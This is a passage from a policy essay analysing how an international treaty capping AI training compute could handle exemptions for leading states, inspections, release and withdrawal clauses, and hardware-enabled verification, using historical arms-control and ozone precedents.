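Finke concentrates on how such a limit should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training computation, while some less capable states remain outside. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke takes the idea from the ozone treaties, whose parties first promised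 to do research and wrote binding limits two years later. For AI, the cap would apply from the start, and the parties would postpone only the conditions for relaxing it.

### Who grants an exception, and for how long

The methyl bromide exemptions are the best evidence for letting other treaty members decide on exemptions, since the American government had to justify each use to outside experts and asked for less of the chemical every year.

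A right to refuse exceptions does little if members are afraid to use it. In the mid-1970s, CoCom's members refused some requests for exceptions, but none from the United States. In 2008, American pressure helped push India's waiver through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Under the draft treaty, the technical body may authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including training runs that would otherwise be banned. The United States and China can each veto these carve-outs, but the other parties have no vote. The two leaders could therefore approve each other's exemptions and reject everyone else's. Giving a vote to members without a large AI industry would make such a bargain harder, as would requiring the technical body to publish its advice before the vote. A leading member could still get its way by pressuring smaller states,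 but it would have to overrule a published assessment.

An exemption that expires every year ends if members can't agree to renew it. Methyl bromide exemptions worked this way, whereas the Indian waiver continues unless every supplier agrees to end it. An AI treaty could follow the methyl bromide model by giving each exempt project a fixed allowance of operations that expires at the end of the year.

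The leading member could get around the expiry date by using the budget to make something that lasts. American companies held large stocks of methyl bromide when the ban began, but those stocks shrank as growers used them. Using a trained model doesn't deplete it, so an exemption for training would also have to limit what the developer may do with the finished model. Otherwise, one year's permission would in effect be permanent.

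Public reporting lets the other members see whether an exemption is growing. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could look up how much gas the United States wanted for each crop, while members of the missile regime share their export refusals only in confidence. The draft treaty is closer to the missile regime. The technical body must report everything it learns about compliance to the United States and China. However, it may give the other parties or the public detailed results of its model tests only if its director thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

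A leading member could classify its exempt work as secret, but that would be harder to justify if the treaty required it to report only the number of exemptions, their size in computing operations and the general purpose of each. Publicity also has drawbacks, because it shows other members what they could ask for and can expose the leader to the charge of hypocrisy that Europeans made over CoCom. Reporting works best if exemptions also expire, because members who object to what they read then have a date on which they can act.

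### Limits that tighten on a schedule

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, which would soon make a fixed limit obsolete. If the limit for the ban fell at the same rate, it would drop from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in a little over four years. The draft requires no approval below 10²².

The draft treaty has no such schedule. It is meant to stop the progress itself by banning research into better training methods and more efficient chips. The director of the technical body may also tighten a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore preserve an outdated limit by withholding its approval.

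Under a schedule, the limit would tighten each year unless the members agreed to stop it, so any member that wanted to keep the old limit would have to persuade the others. Without a schedule, updates can stall, as the deadlock over the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists shows.

A leading member could still reinterpret the unit of measurement. The draft prevents some of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so a developer gains nothing by moving computation into later stages. When there are two ways to count operations, the draft uses the one that gives the higher total.

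A falling limit creates another difficulty, because inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can usually spot a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. One program that identifies data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

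Small sites could still break the ban. At the per-chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, a cluster of 1,000 in 12 days, and a cluster of 100 in four months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips may have no traceable owner.

If the limit fell below what inspectors could detect, a leading member could exempt itself by not enforcing the rule, and the others could not tell. The yearly update should therefore cover inspection methods as well as the limit. Both depend on tracking chips from the factory, which remains feasible while a few companies make nearly all of them.

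### Inspecting the leader

The American law on chemical weapons inspections shows how easily a leading member can accept an inspection system for everyone else but not for itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Convention's but require the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, a protection other parties would not have. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The unequal power to block inspections would be written into the treaty for all parties to accept, like the nuclear powers' privileges under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would make it hard for the two leaders to ask others for full access.

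Each leading state would have inspectors at the other's declared sites and would keep using its own intelligence services. The veto matters most for undeclared sites, where a hidden programme would be. Barring the inspected state from voting would remove its veto. But the Council has only two members, so each could then inspect the other at will, which is a good reason to keep the yearly cap.

The draft also allows lighter inspection of sites that matter to national security, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. It acknowledges that parties may find this unfair. Some difference in treatment is probably unavoidable, since a military data centre holds secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Machines can replace some of the visitors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

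A leading member could also accept equal inspection in the treaty and then remove it through domestic law, as the United States did in 1998. Drafters could guard against this by withholding a state's vote and its right to inspect others until its legislation admitting inspectors is in force.

### A release clause

A release clause frees the other members from a matching part of their duties when one member exempts itself. The earlier embargo model, in which the leader holds 40 per cent of world supply and four followers hold 15 per cent each, illustrates its possible effect.

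In the proportional case, suppose the leader can earn 5 by selling half its supply. A fifth of world supply then leaks, so denial is worth 8 a period instead of 10, and the leader gets 13, which is 3 more than it would get by complying. Now suppose a release clause lets each follower sell half its supply too. Leakage rises from 20 to 50 per cent of world supply, and denial is worth only 5. The leader gets 5 from the embargo and 5 from its sales, which is the same total of 10 it would get by complying, so it gains nothing from the exemption.

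| | Leakage | Leader gets | Each follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Leader sells half, followers hold firm | 20% | 13 | 8 |
| Leader sells half, followers sell half too | 50% | 10 | 6.5 |

Using the clause leaves the followers worse off. Each gets 5 from the weakened embargo and 1.5 from its own sales, which is less than the 8 it would have by holding firm. If the followers decided together whether to use the clause, they would vote against it. A leader that foresaw this would sell half its supply and keep its 13.

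The release therefore has to be automatic. Once the clause frees the followers, each decides for itself, and each does better by selling, whatever the others do. A follower that sells half its supply gains 1.5 and loses only 0.75 from the extra leakage. This incentive to sell makes the threat believable, though it also makes an embargo hard to keep.

These results depend on the leader's earnings and on how much of the followers' supply the clause releases. A leader that earned 6 from its sales would still be better off, with 11. If the clause released only a quarter of each follower's supply, a leader earning 5 would get 11.5. In practice, the followers' sales would push down the price, so the leader would probably earn less than it expected.

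An automatic clause can also speed a collapse. In the threshold case, the embargo fails once leakage reaches 30 per cent. A leader that sells half its supply gets 15 if the followers hold firm and 5 if the clause takes effect, so the clause is a much stronger deterrent than in the proportional case. But if the leader sells anyway, the clause turns a harmless exemption into the end of the embargo, and each follower gets 1.5 instead of 10. A false report of such a sale would also end the embargo, because four followers selling half their supply put 30 per cent on the market even if the leader has sold nothing.

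The risk is greater in an agreement meant to prevent accidents. If each programme outside the limit has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, as assumed earlier, letting four followers join an exempt leader outside it raises the total risk from 10 to 41 per cent. The followers would do better to withhold something else that the leader wants, such as access for its inspectors or supplies of chipmaking equipment. European governments did this in 1999 by refusing chemical inspections while keeping to the ban.

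A leading member would probably try to defeat a release clause by denying that it had exempted itself, so the trigger should be an event that outsiders can observe, such as a published export licence, a missed inspection date or a declared training run above the limit. Even then, a secret exemption would not trigger the clause. The MATCH Act would penalise allies that weakened their controls but would not release them from any obligation if Washington weakened its own.

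### Terms for leaving

A member that cannot get an exemption may withdraw, so the withdrawal terms affect how well the other features work. The two proposals differ most on these terms.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, then agreed relaxation, a two-year extension or an end |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that endanger supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
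| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Purpose of the notice period | To confirm that the departing state can no longer build dangerous AI | To let members respond to an outsider that is catching up |
| Duties on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment | None specified |

Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that state. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one frontier data centre was built in about four. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

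Scher and colleagues' draft agreement addresses the danger that a departing state could itself pose. In the 12 months before it leaves, the state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems afterward. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the draft allows the remaining parties to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

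Each period would work badly in the situation the other was designed for. If an outsider built a data centre in four months, a member under the longer period would have to wait another eight to leave, and might break the treaty instead. If the departing state were a leader, four months would give the remaining members little time, because the leader would already have its data centres and could start a large training run on the day it left. A treaty could allow the short period only when an independent body confirmed that an outsider was close to the limit, and require a year otherwise. Without that condition, the leader would choose the shorter period for any departure.

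Duties after exit would bind small states much more than the leading ones. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond any historical precedent they could readily find, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is even harder to imagine the United States or China surrendering its chip factories because it had left a treaty. Threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres might also start the war the treaty was partly meant to avoid.

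Older treaties suggest two milder terms, a minimum period of membership and a withdrawal clause that ends the treaty for all. The ozone treaties barred withdrawal for the first four years, and no state has left them. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any party could give two years' notice after an initial period, and the treaty then ended for everyone. Japan eventually gave notice. Ending the limits for every member denies a departing leader the advantage of being the only one free to build, and the two years give the others time to prepare or to offer it better terms. The drawback is that any single member can end the agreement.

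### Joint control of the hardware

Drafters could try to build the rule into the chips so that no single member could reinterpret it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could record what the chip does and prove it to other governments without revealing the rest of the owner's work. It could also block forbidden calculations.

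In the stricter version, every chip follows a set of rules that its owner cannot change. New rules take effect only if all the major states in the agreement sign them cryptographically. Each set expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules, but a majority can extend the current set if the states cannot agree on a replacement. A government could not reinterpret these rules on its own, as the United States did with the missile regime's drone rule in 2020, because its reading would not change how the chips work. A simpler arrangement would let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing by withholding an operating licence.

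Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to defeat such a system. A state with its own chip factories could make chips without the extra processor. It could report some chips lost and move them to a secret site. Most seriously, it could find a flaw that lets its own chips bypass the restrictions, then refuse to sign the update to fix it, leaving every other state bound by the rules. To guard against hidden weaknesses in the design, two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed.

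Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies conduct may be more stable than one that enforces rules automatically. If one state escapes automatic enforcement, the others might need months to free their own chips before they can respond, whereas they can respond at once to a breach of a verification-only agreement. Their reasoning also applies to exemptions, because a leading state has less to gain from an open exemption if everyone can respond quickly.

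Most of the hardware does not exist yet. Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but noted that inspectors in data centres can often substitute for the missing technology.

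| Method | What it can do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Confirm that chips stay where they should | Available now, if governments grant access |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Show who used how many chips | Available now, but only within one company |
| Classifying work by power and network use | Tell AI training from other work | 95 per cent accurate in tests; unproven against deliberate evasion |
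| Slowing the links between groups of chips | Let chips run models but not train large ones together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment, and physical access |
| Counting operations on the chip | Enforce a compute threshold directly | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

By the estimates in the last row, chips that count their own operations would be in wide use five and a half to eight years after development began, so an agreement of the length Finke proposes could expire first. Some estimates are shorter. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect fitting it to take one or two years if governments are already tracking the chips. But in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the first estimates in 2024.

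Because monitoring chips are not yet mature, a treaty signed soon would depend on foreign inspectors, whom AI companies have the most reason to keep out. A leading member could cite the chips' immaturity to justify an exemption from inspection, promising to accept monitoring once they were ready. An expiry date on the exemption would give that member a reason to fund research on the chips.

### If the leader refuses to sign

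Every one of these features takes something from the leading member, which could decide not to join at all. A calculation by Aarne and Petrie helps to show why. They compare keeping an agreement, which they value at 1, with breaking it to race for a decisive lead in AI. Racing pays if

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1,

where *W* is the value of winning, *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the state which breaks the agreement wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, racing pays only if the state has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think this is unlikely if others detect a violation quickly.

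Their model treats the two sides as equals. A state with a large lead might put its chance of winning at 80 per cent. Racing would then be worth 1.08, and the state would rather not be bound. It would change its mind if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. A leader content with its present advantage might also value victory at less than 1.5. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to resist any promise to preserve the balance of power and to offer narrower assurances instead, such as a promise not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

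The other states could sign a stricter treaty without the leader, as governments have done before. They banned anti-personnel mines without the largest military powers, and 95 states, none of them nuclear-armed, have signed the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. The Paris Agreement on climate change has survived two American decisions to leave, and no other country has withdrawn.

In the proportional case of the embargo model, a treaty still has some value without the leader. If the leader stays out and earns 10 by selling everything, followers that keep to the embargo get 6 each, compared with 3 if everyone sells. But the leader gets 16 in total, more than it could get by complying or by claiming a half-size exemption inside the treaty. Followers therefore reward the leader for staying out if their restraint is unconditional.

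The followers could instead make their own restraint depend on the leader's signature, as Russia's parliament did when it tied START II to the survival of the ABM Treaty. If nobody held back, the leader would get only 10. It would do better to join with permission to sell a quarter of its supply, which would give it 11.5 and each follower 9. But the followers would hurt themselves by carrying out this threat, except in the threshold case, where the leader's sales alone are enough to end the embargo and a treaty without the leader is worthless.

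An agreement to prevent superintelligence is close to the threshold case. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A treaty among only states far from the frontier would not delay the most dangerous systems. It might reduce accidents, but only if some of its members could otherwise have built such systems.

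A weaker AI treaty that includes the United States and China is better than a strict one without them, provided that its exemptions are limited. Countries that ban mines can protect their own civilians whether or not the United States joins, but with AI the leading states' exempt work could be the main danger. The treaty could reasonably let each of these states train a few models above its limit, under inspection and with permits that expire every year. This would be much better than an unlimited exemption for defence.

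Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits in stages. A leader that would refuse the full treaty might accept the first stage, but it might also stop there, having learned a good deal about its rivals and given up nothing. Stopping would be less attractive if the treaty set fixed dates for the later stages and freed the other members from their reporting duties when the leader missed one.
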